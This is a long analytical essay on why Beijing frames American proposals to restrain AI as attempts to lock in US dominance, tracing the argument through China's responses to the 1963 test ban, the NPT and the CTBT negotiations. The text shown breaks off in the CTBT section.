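# Why the Chinese government sees American proposals to restrain AI as attempts to preserve dominance, and what its arms-control history shows

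## The objection, the proposals and who speaks for Beijing

The Chinese government has long objected to American arms-control proposals, arguing that the leading country proposes limits that would keep it in the lead. Beijing made this argument in 1963 against the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space but not underground. It did so again over the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which recognises five nuclear-armed states and bars all other members from having nuclear weapons. China joined the NPT in 1992, and in 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions but has not entered into force. By 2026 Chinese officials and state newspapers were making much the same argument against American proposals on artificial intelligence (AI).

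The objection makes two claims, one about effect and one about motive. The first is that rules restraining AI cause lock-in, meaning they stop the side that is behind from catching up. The second is that Americans propose such rules because of lock-in and use safety as a pretext. Readers can check the first claim against the terms of a proposal, but they have to judge the second from what American officials and executives say and do. Both claims could be true even if the danger is real, because a limit can reduce a risk and still favour whoever was ahead when it took effect.

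Four terms recur in the AI dispute. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run such models. An export control is a government rule that bans selling a good or technology abroad or requires a licence to do so. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model so that it cheaply gains some of that model's abilities.

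### Three kinds of restraint

A restraint proposal is any proposal that a state or company should limit how it builds, obtains or uses a technology. The phrase covers measures that have little in common.

A denial measure keeps a technology from another country without asking for its consent. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting states formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, restricts sales of nuclear equipment in this way. In AI, the main example is the export controls on advanced chips that the United States imposed on China in October 2022. According to Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, the controls had a modest effect at first because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and the American chipmaker Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. But in late 2022 the controls looked like a major and perhaps existential threat to Chinese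 AI.

A conduct rule limits how a country uses a technology it already has. China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first is one example. An AI example came in late 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in 2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached.

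A capability limit restricts how powerful a system may become or how fast it may improve. The CTBT is partly a capability limit, since a state that cannot test warheads has trouble developing new designs. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for something similar in AI, a slowdown across the industry so that safety measures could catch up.

American policy debate and the American bureaucracy usually keep these three separate. Asia Society describes a system in which different agencies handle model testing, national-security review, industrial policy and diplomacy. An official who wants a shared rule about nuclear launch may have no say in which chips Nvidia can sell.

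Chinese commentators tend to see American chip controls and proposals for mutual limits on AI as a single policy, with some reason. Compute limits which models a developer can train, so chip controls in effect cap AI capability in one country only. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes nearly this point in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn. In Cai's account, the first Trump administration targeted particular companies, such as Huawei. The Biden administration then looked for what determines "the ceiling on capability" and controlled it, and the second Trump administration added a drive to get the rest of the world using American AI. Cai argues that all three acted on the premise that China is America's most important competitor in AI. A reader who accepts this history is likely to see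 a proposal for mutual limits as a continuation of the same policy.

Some Americans also link restraining AI to preserving the American lead. *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Amodei's September essay asked both for Chinese cooperation in slowing AI down and for continued restrictions on chip sales to keep the American edge. In the story, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says this raises the question in Beijing of what cooperation on safety would consist of while Washington restricts China's compute.

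Still, the lumping together is only a tendency, and Chinese officials and scholars can evidently tell the kinds of restraint apart when a limit requires China to give up little. Xi accepted the Lima conduct rule two years into the chip controls, and in May 2026 he and President Trump agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Cai recommends cooperation on human control of nuclear weapons and on common methods for testing models, since neither would require a country to open up its most sensitive technology.

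### Which Americans are proposing

"American proposals" can mean US government policy or the opinions of people who do not control it. The calls for a slowdown in September 2026 came from company heads. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, publicly agreed with Amodei, while Trump opposed a slowdown. Trump said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins".

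This counts against the Chinese objection, because the government accused of wanting to freeze the AI race was refusing to slow down. But it also gives the objection some support, because Trump openly named the lead over China as his goal.

The companies also take sides on that goal. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Anthropic has also written that America's task is largely to avoid squandering its advantage. But Cai notes that Nvidia favours selling China all but the most advanced chips, and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has argued against banning Chinese models. An essay by one chief executive is therefore good evidence of what that company wants but weak evidence of what Washington intends, a distinction Chinese state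 newspapers often pass over.

### Whose words count as the government's

Professional analysts of Chinese official comment consider who is speaking before they consider what is said. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) cites the rule of Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, that a comment's authority depends on its issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy. Xi, as party leader and president, is at the top. Among official protests, a statement in the name of the whole government outranks one in the name of a ministry, which outranks one by the ministry's spokesperson. Spokespersons' answers at routine press briefings rank lowest.

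Analysts built this ladder to read warnings in military crises, so it is only a rough guide to technology policy. Still, much of "China's response" on AI ranks low on it. When foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", he was replying to a question at a regular briefing. His answer is official, but it does not show that senior leaders had considered the proposal.

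Xi's own most prominent statement, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), is milder. Speaking at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, he urged countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". He said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned against a new "historical injustice". He did not name the United States in these passages, though Fortune (2026) linked the remark about national security to American-led restrictions on advanced technology. In the same speech, Xi called for measures to prevent loss of control over AI. China's top leader thus objects to dominance and to denying countries technology, but accepts that AI needs some limits.

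The foreign ministry states the objection most often. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the ministry's Department of Arms Control coordinates its AI policy, and the department's chief holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs. Sun Xiaobo spoke under that title at a United Nations dialogue in Xi'an in August (Sun 2026, *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo*). Arms-control diplomats therefore also handle AI, which makes it easy for them to apply older nuclear arguments to it. The commerce ministry, which deals with export controls, has used harsher language. When American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation in September 2026, the commerce ministry called the charge groundless and accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry".

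China's binding AI rules come mainly from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, rather than from either ministry. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across the government, and the Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. Sheehan concedes that outsiders can only make informed guesses about the politics among these bodies, but he thinks the officials who are well placed to talk to Americans often have little power at home, while powerful officials often lack the experience or the wish to talk.

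The security and cyberspace bodies are a better guide than press briefings to what the Chinese state fears from AI. In 2025 two organisations under the cyberspace regulator published a framework of AI risks that includes loss of human control, and it now guides the writing of technical standards. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Both the framework and his call concern hazards to China, and they would make little sense if officials thought AI danger was an American invention.

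### Newspapers, scholars and outside experts

Foreign reporters quote *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid under the party's main newspaper, *People's Daily*, more than its standing warrants. A *People's Daily* editorial carries the authority of the party's Central Committee, but in Miller's view *Global Times* lacks that authority because it is a commercial paper that does not speak for its parent. RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) cites the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss's description of *Global Times* as showing "the bounds of acceptable policy debate in China". In The China Project's guide, Weiss adds that quick and angry commentary can indicate domestic pressure on the government, though the government is allowing that pressure to exist. However, the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"* finds that the propaganda system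 has used *Global Times* to send deliberately vague signals. So when *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, it showed that the accusation was acceptable in Beijing, but not that the leadership had adopted it.

*China Daily*, the state's English-language newspaper, needs similar care. Ding's *Telling Real News from Propaganda* recounts that the US State Department designated it an operative of the Chinese state in 2020, along with *People's Daily* and the news agency Xinhua. Yet in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), a transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Lin disowned an offensive *China Daily* video as "not an act of the government". A speech by Xi is just as good evidence of the government's position when *China Daily* prints it, but the paper's own commentary is much weaker evidence.

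Scholars with state ties fall somewhere between officials and private citizens. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents Chinese AI institutions abroad, includes Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the government adviser Xue Lan. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that its leaders credibly claim official support, though the exact relationship is unclear. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, on the blog logogram, reasonably suggests that such people generally avoid contradicting the party, and that some repeat messages on instruction, but that they have considerable room to say what they think where the leadership has not settled its view. Cai's interview fits that description. It shows how a well-placed Chinese specialist reasons, but it does not commit the government to anything. Independent experts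 outside China can add context and raise doubts, but they have no authority to state Beijing's position.

An official statement at any level shows a position but does not prove that the speaker believes it. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum at Stanford University, Rebecca Arcesati could not tell from Xi's July speech whether China's leaders share the worries of foreign AI safety researchers, and Xiaomeng Lu left open whether the speech's new emphasis on safety was strategic or opportunistic. The motive for the lock-in accusation is also uncertain, since an official might make it out of conviction, to win over developing countries, or to get better terms in an agreement. RAND's tests for Chinese military threats help a little, by checking whether a ministry or higher body has spoken, whether former officials repeat the message, and whether the government then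 takes action that requires some sacrifice.

Selective quotation can also mislead. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research and advocacy group, collects Chinese statements in favour of coordination going back to 2017. The statements are real, but Chinese sources also made accusations of containment in the same years.

### The official vocabulary

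Hegemony (*baquan*) is the official Chinese term for one power's domination of others. Beijing has also applied it to countries other than the United States. In 1978, it accused Vietnam of seeking "regional hegemony" in Indochina with Soviet backing.

Monopoly is the narrower, economic charge, and translation can create it. In June 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI "should not be owned by major countries", according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). The headline of another English version, Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026), uses "monopoly" instead, so an argument that depends on one English word from a Chinese briefing is weak.

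Containment was the American strategy of limiting Soviet expansion during the Cold War. Someone who calls an AI proposal containment means that it is aimed at China's rise, whatever danger its backers cite.

The Biden administration used the phrase "small yard, high fence" for its promise to guard a small number of critical technologies very strictly and leave the rest of trade alone. Cai complains that the yard kept growing as Washington restricted chips, chipmaking equipment, software and high-bandwidth memory, one after another. Xi's objection to "overstretching" national security is a more general form of the same complaint, and it predates his speech. The Nation's *China urges against drawing 'ideological lines' in AI development* quotes Guo opposing the "generalization" of national security in February 2025, after Vice President JD Vance attacked authoritarian uses of AI at a summit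 in Paris. *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Guo urged an end to "technological coercion" in April 2026, after the White House accused China of stealing from American AI laboratories.

"Discriminatory" is the word with the longest history in arms control, where it describes a rule that gives some states rights it withholds from others. Chinese spokespersons now use it loosely. Mao asked in June 2026 for a "non-discriminatory environment for AI development", and a month later Lin applied the word to an American visa rule for journalists. In the nuclear case the word had an exact meaning, because the NPT allows five of its members to have nuclear weapons and forbids all the others to have them.

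## 1963 to 1979: rejecting the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963 and invited other states to join. A state that joined could test only underground, and only if the radioactive debris stayed inside its own territory, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains. It also promised not to help any other country carry out a banned test.

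These terms burdened some countries far more than others. By 1963 the Americans and the Soviets had each set off hundreds of nuclear explosions, and the Americans in particular knew how to test underground. China had not yet tested a nuclear device. Underground tests are harder to prepare and measure, and Chinese engineers exploded their first device on a tower in 1964 and did not test underground until 1969. If China had signed in 1963 and complied, they would have had to start with underground tests.

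The promise not to help others also mattered to China, whose programme had begun with Soviet aid. Moscow had promised to supply a sample atomic bomb, but in June 1959, while it was negotiating a test ban with Washington and London, it wrote to Beijing that it would withhold the sample. Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2001), a history drawn from declassified American documents, adds that the Soviets had delivered none of the key components for a planned plutonium complex when their aid ended.

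Beijing made this quarrel public in August 1963. According to Time's *The Nonsigners*, Beijing accused the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, of breaking his promise so that he could bring President Eisenhower "a gift" before their talks at Camp David. An accusation made during a feud is poor evidence of Khrushchev's motive, but the order of events gave Chinese leaders a reason to distrust test-ban talks. They had lost Soviet help with the bomb while Moscow was discussing limits with the Americans.

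### The statement of 31 July 1963

The Chinese government responded to the test ban treaty five days before the signing ceremony with a statement in the name of the whole government, the highest grade of official protest. *News from the Mainland* (1963), in the unfriendly magazine Taiwan Review, quoted the statement at length, and the CIA's *Survey of Communist Bloc Broadcasts* (1963) summarised it.

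Beijing objected that the treaty separated ending tests from prohibiting nuclear weapons, which in its view made it legal to go on manufacturing, stockpiling and using them. It also objected that the treaty still allowed underground tests. In August 1962 the Soviet negotiator Kuznetsov had opposed a similar American and British proposal, saying it would give the West a one-sided military advantage because the United States could keep improving its weapons through underground tests. Beijing published his remarks, along with similar ones by Khrushchev, and accused the Soviets of a complete reversal.

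If the leading nuclear powers could keep improving their weapons, the test ban treaty restrained only the states that had yet to test. Beijing concluded that the three powers were trying to "consolidate their nuclear monopoly and bind the hands" of the countries they threatened. *'Nuclear Blackmail'* (1963), a report from the day before in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, quotes a Chinese commentary saying that the treaty "cannot restrict the United States, whereas it can restrict others". Beijing called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" and refused to join it.

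Some of this criticism was accurate, and supporters of the treaty agreed. In the Senate debate printed in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, one senator assured a colleague that it was "in no way a disarmament treaty" and did nothing to inhibit the use of weapons. Iraq, which was among the first to sign, told a United Nations committee that it was disappointed that underground tests remained legal. The Soviet government had no good answer to the quotations from 1962, replying that science was developing fast and that "what was unacceptable only yesterday might prove most useful today". But the treaty did reduce radioactive fallout, which harmed people everywhere, and that was a benefit even if the treaty also protected a monopoly.

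The statement also contained a counter-proposal. Premier Zhou Enlai sent it to the world's heads of government on 2 August, in a letter that Peking Review (1963) printed. All countries would declare that they would not use, make, test, stockpile, import or export nuclear weapons. They would destroy the existing weapons, along with the missiles and aircraft that carried them, and close the institutions that designed them. China listed four steps to take first:

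- dismantle all military bases on foreign soil and bring home any nuclear weapons held abroad;
- create nuclear-free zones in Central Europe, Africa, Latin America and an Asian and Pacific region that would include the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan;
- stop all trade in nuclear weapons and in the technical data for making them;
- end all nuclear tests, including those underground.

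A world summit would then discuss the whole programme.

The proposal was consistent in principle with the objection, since China was offering to stay without the bomb if everyone else gave it up, and no country would keep a lead. But the plan included no way to verify compliance, and its early steps required most from other countries, above all the United States, which had many foreign bases. Washington called the plan "sweeping and unrealistic" and Moscow called it propaganda. The American monitors thought Beijing had proposed it for fear of being alone in opposing a popular treaty. Chinese leaders could also be fairly sure that nobody would accept, so the offer did not put their own programme at risk. Only days earlier, the senior official Guo Moruo had said that someone would soon break the nuclear monopoly, and a Czechoslovak broadcast pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with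 a plan to abolish the weapons.

The argument about the treaty was also about whether China needed a bomb at all. Moscow maintained that its own nuclear forces protected every socialist country, including China. The Soviet government added that two or three bombs would exhaust the Chinese economy without solving China's problem, according to *'China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs'*, an NZPA-Reuter report from August 1963. A Chinese delegate at a conference in Hiroshima that month called the claim of Soviet protection an insult. After 1959 Beijing was unlikely to accept permanent protection by an ally, particularly one that was signing agreements with the country China feared most.

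### What Washington wanted

On 15 August 1963 the State Department denied that the United States had colluded with Moscow to keep China from getting nuclear weapons. Its spokesman called the accusation "clearly another propaganda attempt", according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. American records released decades later show that President Kennedy had been trying to get Moscow to help do this for most of that year.

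The most direct evidence comes from Kennedy, who told his National Security Council on 22 January that "our primary purpose" in the treaty negotiations was to "halt or delay the development of an atomic capability by the Chinese Communists". He expected China to be America's main antagonist from the late 1960s onward and thought the Soviets would be equally glad to use an agreement to pressure Beijing. The next day W. Averell Harriman, a senior diplomat, wrote to him that once Moscow and Washington had agreed, they could together compel China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary".

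Burr and Richelson report that in February a Pentagon official asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, how the United States might persuade or coerce China into signing a test ban. In April the Chiefs replied with a list that included blockades, sabotage, an invasion by the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, air attacks on nuclear plants and a tactical nuclear strike. In their covering memo they called overt force unrealistic, because China might sign under pressure and then cheat, but they judged that force would work better with Soviet help. In May McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, asked the Soviet ambassador for a private talk about China, but the ambassador declined.

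When Harriman went to Moscow in July to conclude the test ban, Kennedy instructed him to sound out Khrushchev on "limiting or preventing Chinese nuclear development". Harriman was to ask whether Khrushchev would act himself or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He would not isolate Beijing while France was also refusing to sign, and he predicted that a China with nuclear weapons would become "more restrained". The State Department's denial in August was therefore correct only in that Moscow had turned the Americans down.

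The United States kept planning without the Soviets. On 31 July, the day of the Chinese statement, a senior Pentagon official secretly asked for a plan to bomb China's nuclear plants with conventional weapons. In September Kennedy discussed commando raids with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, and asked whether it was possible to fly 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, in northern China, without losing the aircraft. The Joint Chiefs finished the bombing plan in December, but it required so many flights that they suggested looking at nuclear weapons instead.

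How seriously Kennedy meant any of this is still in dispute. Bundy later described it as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The bombing plan shows that there was planning, but Kennedy never approved an attack, and his questions about the commando raid suggest that he doubted it would work. China was only one of Washington's reasons for wanting a test ban. Documents from the negotiations, published by the National Security Archive, show concern about world opinion, pressure from allies, the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of nuclear weapons in general. Kennedy may have stressed China in January partly to win over his military chiefs, who opposed a ban. Even so, his private statement of his main purpose is hard to dismiss, because he followed it with an approach to Khrushchev.

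Officials who studied the question more closely were less alarmed. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, concluded in October 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. According to the National Security Archive, he recognised that the bomb had "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its territory. A second study in April 1964 found that a strike would delay the Chinese programme by perhaps four or five years and might miss important targets. The concern about targets was justified. American intelligence wrongly believed that Baotou contained a plutonium reactor, and Johnson himself wrote that the uranium plant at Lanzhou might be impossible to complete, when it had already begun producing fuel for the first bomb.

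One passage in Johnson's analysis bears directly on the Chinese suspicion, because in it an American official considered that a treaty China had refused to join could help to justify bombing the country. Johnson reasoned that other countries might accept an attack on China if it was openly flouting worldwide arms-control agreements. He set the idea aside because China would probably have tested before such agreements existed.

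On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let the Chinese nuclear test go ahead rather than attack without provocation. Bundy raised China's nuclear programme with the Soviet ambassador once more, but again failed to secure Soviet cooperation.

Beijing had seen none of these papers when it issued its statement. It based its view on the terms of the treaty, the loss of Soviet aid and public remarks by American officials about profiting from the Sino-Soviet split. A day later, Kennedy told reporters that a nuclear-armed China would be a "menacing situation" and that he wanted to take steps to make it less likely. Beijing judged American intentions more accurately than Soviet ones. It described the treaty as an alliance between Washington and Moscow against China, but Khrushchev had refused to join such an alliance.

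### The first test and the no-first-use pledge

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 and explained why the same day in the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964). The statement repeated the charge that the test ban was a fraud, and added that in the year since the ban the United States had carried out several dozen underground tests and continued to improve its weapons. It said China's aim was "to break the nuclear monopoly of the nuclear powers" and eventually to eliminate nuclear weapons. In September 2026 China's commerce ministry also used the word "monopoly" about American AI.

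In the statement, the Chinese government argued that the spread of nuclear weapons could lead to a reduction in their number. "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty," it wrote of the United States and its partners. Once their opponents also had the bomb, it reasoned, nuclear threats would lose force and the nuclear powers would be more willing to accept a ban. The argument's weakness is that any country with an enemy can use it, and American officials worried that India and Japan would do so in response to China.

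China also promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances", which was the origin of its no-first-use policy. It again proposed a world summit, this time asking as a more modest first step that countries that had nuclear weapons, or soon would, promise not to use them against each other or against any country without them.

The pledge was a conduct rule, and China gave up little by making it. China had tested only one device and had no missile to carry it, so a first strike would only have invited China's own destruction. Robert Johnson had already judged a Chinese first strike "exceedingly unlikely" unless the mainland was under serious attack. Nobody outside China could verify the pledge. But it was a unilateral promise that the United States was unwilling to make, and it let China favour restraint while rejecting a limit on how far its arsenal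 could develop.

China had reasons to build the bomb besides its objection to a nuclear monopoly. Mao Zedong authorised the programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan and eight years before the test ban. Burr and Richelson report that he thought even a few weapons would raise China's international prestige. China would almost certainly have wanted the bomb even under a fairer treaty, unless that treaty disarmed everyone.

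Official Chinese accounts have since become milder. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, a short history of the 1963 and 1964 statements, describes the disarmament proposals and the no-first-use pledge in detail but omits the words "fraud" and "monopoly".

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the NPT on 1 July 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and forbids them to pass their weapons to others. The other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept international inspection of their civilian nuclear plants. In return, the treaty affirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but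 it sets no deadline.

Beijing condemned the Non-Proliferation Treaty as another attempt by the two superpowers to protect their monopoly. It called the treaty discriminatory, which accurately describes the text. India made the same complaint and has never joined.

Defenders of the treaty reply that unequal rules can still leave the weaker party better off. If a country and its neighbours all forgo nuclear weapons, it no longer has to choose between an expensive arms programme and living under threat. It also gains access to reactors and medical uses of nuclear technology that suppliers might otherwise refuse to share. This is a strong reply for a country that did not intend to build a bomb. It is weaker on security against the nuclear powers themselves, because the NPT contains no promise that they will not attack members who have disarmed. China had asked for such a promise in 1964.

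China's position in 1968 was also odd, because the treaty it condemned as discriminatory placed it among the five privileged nuclear-weapon states. It had tested a bomb more than two years before the treaty's cut-off date. In 1963 Beijing had been defending its own chance to catch up, but the 1968 treaty would have locked in its advantage over India and Japan. By objecting, it could speak for countries without the bomb while keeping its own. China joined the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state in 1992.

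The American motive for a treaty had also changed. When talks on non-proliferation became serious in August 1962, Secretary of State Dean Rusk saw China as a target, and Beijing protested bitterly to Moscow that the Soviet Union had no right to take on obligations for China. In October 1963 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Kennedy that an agreement would make China's political situation "more difficult and delicate". Once China had tested a bomb, a treaty could no longer keep it from getting one. In January 1965 a committee appointed by President Johnson called for a non-proliferation treaty but tacitly accepted that China would keep its bomb, and recommended drawing Beijing into arms-control agreements. By then the main worry was which countries might follow China. China's suspicion had been well founded in 1962 but was out of date by the time the treaty opened for signature.

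### Refusing the superpowers' arms talks

In 1971 the Soviet Union proposed a conference of the five nuclear powers. China refused to join talks limited to nuclear states and renewed its call for a summit of all countries. It also asked the United States and the Soviet Union to promise, separately or together, never to use nuclear weapons first, as The Nanjinger recounts. The two countries kept negotiating with each other. They agreed in 1972 to freeze the number of long-range missile launchers, and in 1979 they signed a treaty that capped missiles and bombers.

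Chinese diplomats dismissed these agreements as sham disarmament, with some justification. The 1972 freeze limited launchers but not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union could put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals grew during the decade. China had far fewer weapons than either country and saw no reason to accept limits alongside them.

However, it overlooked a benefit to China. American officials had justified missile defences in the 1960s partly by pointing to future Chinese missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the superpowers signed in 1972 along with the freeze, sharply limited those defences. This made a small Chinese missile force more likely to get through, although China had not signed or given up anything.

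### What the treaties prevented

China did not join the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and it tested a nuclear bomb in the open air in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb less than three years later. Staying out hurt China diplomatically, because more than a hundred states signed. They included Pakistan, whose ambassador had discussed strategy towards the treaty with Zhou on 12 August 1963, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963). The treaty failed in its main purpose by the standard Kennedy had set in January 1963, when he said that a treaty without China would "not be very meaningful".

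Beijing was largely right about the test ban's effect on the leading nuclear powers. The National Security Archive concludes that the treaty "facilitated superpower nuclear arms development" by making underground tests routine. As China argued, the ban would have locked in the disadvantage of a state that signed before testing, though nobody can know how long having to test underground would have delayed a Chinese bomb. The NPT put no such obstacle in China's way and mainly restrained states that had never tested.

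The measures that hindered China's nuclear programme were ones that other countries could take without its agreement. The Soviet Union withdrew its help in 1959 and 1960, leaving Chinese engineers to finish the work alone. After China's 1964 nuclear test, the Johnson administration turned to trade controls, working with allies to keep advanced products out of China's nuclear plants.

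## 1980 to 1996: joining treaties China had condemned

In 1980 China took up its seat at the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where states negotiate arms-control treaties. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and by the end of 1996 it had also signed the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Gill and Medeiros write in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000) that China had condemned all three treaties for years.

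China gave up little in its early steps. In 1984 it joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. Sha Zukang, who later led China's test-ban delegation, recalls in Heilmann's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016) that Beijing at first saw the agency as a "watchdog" for the developed countries. Beijing's opinion improved as the agency helped China's new nuclear industry meet technical standards. In 1986 China promised not to test in the atmosphere again. It had last done so in 1980 and could test underground, so its engineers could easily do without atmospheric tests. From then on China followed the main rule of the 1963 treaty it had called a fraud, though it never signed it.

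China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and ratified it in April 1997. The convention required more of its members, because inspectors can demand access to a member's territory at short notice. But it bans chemical weapons for every member, so it does not discriminate between members as the NPT does.

Sha attributes the change mainly to Deng Xiaoping, whose opening of China gave it relations with nearly all the major powers. Old-school officials had asked why China should join treaties that other countries had written before Beijing entered the United Nations. Gill and Medeiros add the more immediate reason that China joined the NPT during a diplomatic campaign to repair its image after the army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989. France, the only other recognised nuclear power outside the treaty, had also announced in 1991 that it would join, which would have left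 China as the only one outside.

### What recognition gave China

When China joined the NPT in March 1992, it accepted the privileged status the treaty had offered it since 1968. It could keep its nuclear weapons and build more, and it did not have to open its weapons plants to inspectors. It promised not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, to export nuclear materials only under inspection, and to pursue disarmament, with no deadline. Japan, South Korea and Vietnam had already promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and China's membership made it easier for Beijing to hold them to that promise.

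Recognition also brought China into a small group of five recognised nuclear powers. During the test-ban talks the five met privately every week, and other delegations largely put off discussing what the treaty would ban until the five had settled it. The five have continued to coordinate, and China's 2026 report to the NPT review conference, published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses a format they agreed on in 2013. In the same report, China still says it built the bomb to "break the nuclear monopoly".

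Some officials in Beijing remained uncomfortable with this position. The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, so in 1995 its members had to decide how long to extend it. Sha had spent nearly three years working alongside the American envoy Thomas Graham for an indefinite extension. He says he learned only when he reached New York that his government had decided to support a 25-year extension instead. One of its reasons was the old objection that a permanent treaty would let the five recognized nuclear states keep their weapons forever.

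Sha asked Beijing to reconsider. He pointed out that many of the countries sponsoring indefinite extension were poor countries China counted as friends, and that the sponsors already made up a majority of the 178 members. He also argued that under a fixed term, countries that wanted the bomb would know when they could legally have it and could start preparing. Beijing changed its mind again and supported indefinite extension.

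Sha told this story two decades later, gave himself the leading role, and misdated China's accession to the NPT by a year, so the details may be unreliable. If he is broadly right, China's objection from the 1960s was still strong enough in 1995 to prevail in Beijing for a time. Only a state with nuclear weapons would find his argument about countries preparing for the bomb so persuasive, and China had come to value treaties that locked in an advantage it held.

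### What the test ban would cost

Unlike the NPT, the CTBT limited China's own arsenal. Gill and Medeiros call it the first multilateral agreement in which China accepted a verifiable cap on its own weapons capabilities.

When test-ban negotiations opened in January 1994, China had carried out far fewer nuclear tests than the United States. *US can untie the nuclear knot* (Sha, 2014), an article in China Daily, gives totals of 1,032 tests for the United States, 210 for France, and 45 each for China and Britain. The United States averaged about 22 tests a year between 1945 and 1992, so China's 45 tests equalled about two years of American testing. The United States had stopped testing in September 1992, but China was still testing when the negotiations began.

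Designers use tests to find out whether a new warhead works and to check their computer models. Each extra test was therefore probably worth more to China than to a country that already had results from a thousand. China's weapons scientists argued that the country was "not technically ready" for a ban. They pointed out that the United States was paying for a large programme to keep its warheads reliable without explosions. They also worried that American missile defences would widen the gap between the two countries. A country facing such defences wants new warheads that are small and light enough for each missile to carry several, or to carry decoys as well.

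China could still stop nuclear testing because, under its no-first-use policy, it planned only to strike back, mainly at cities. Older, heavier warheads can do that if enough of them survive an attack and reach their targets.

### Closing the loopholes

In its first major statement at the talks, China demanded a text with no loopholes, arguing that the more advanced nuclear powers would use them for "further development and improvement of nuclear weapons". The suspicion was reasonable, since the other four recognised powers were privately discussing how large an explosion the treaty should still allow, according to Rebecca Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009). By her account, the Americans wanted to permit yields equivalent to 1.8 kilograms of explosive, the British about 45 kilograms, the Russians 10 tonnes and the French 100 to 300 tonnes. Johnson had campaigned for a test ban at Greenpeace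 before she reported on the talks, and she is critical of all five powers.

China proposed to ban any weapon test that released nuclear energy and declined to name a yield threshold. This was also a bargaining position, since other delegations understood that China would want a threshold of something like 500 tonnes if there had to be one.

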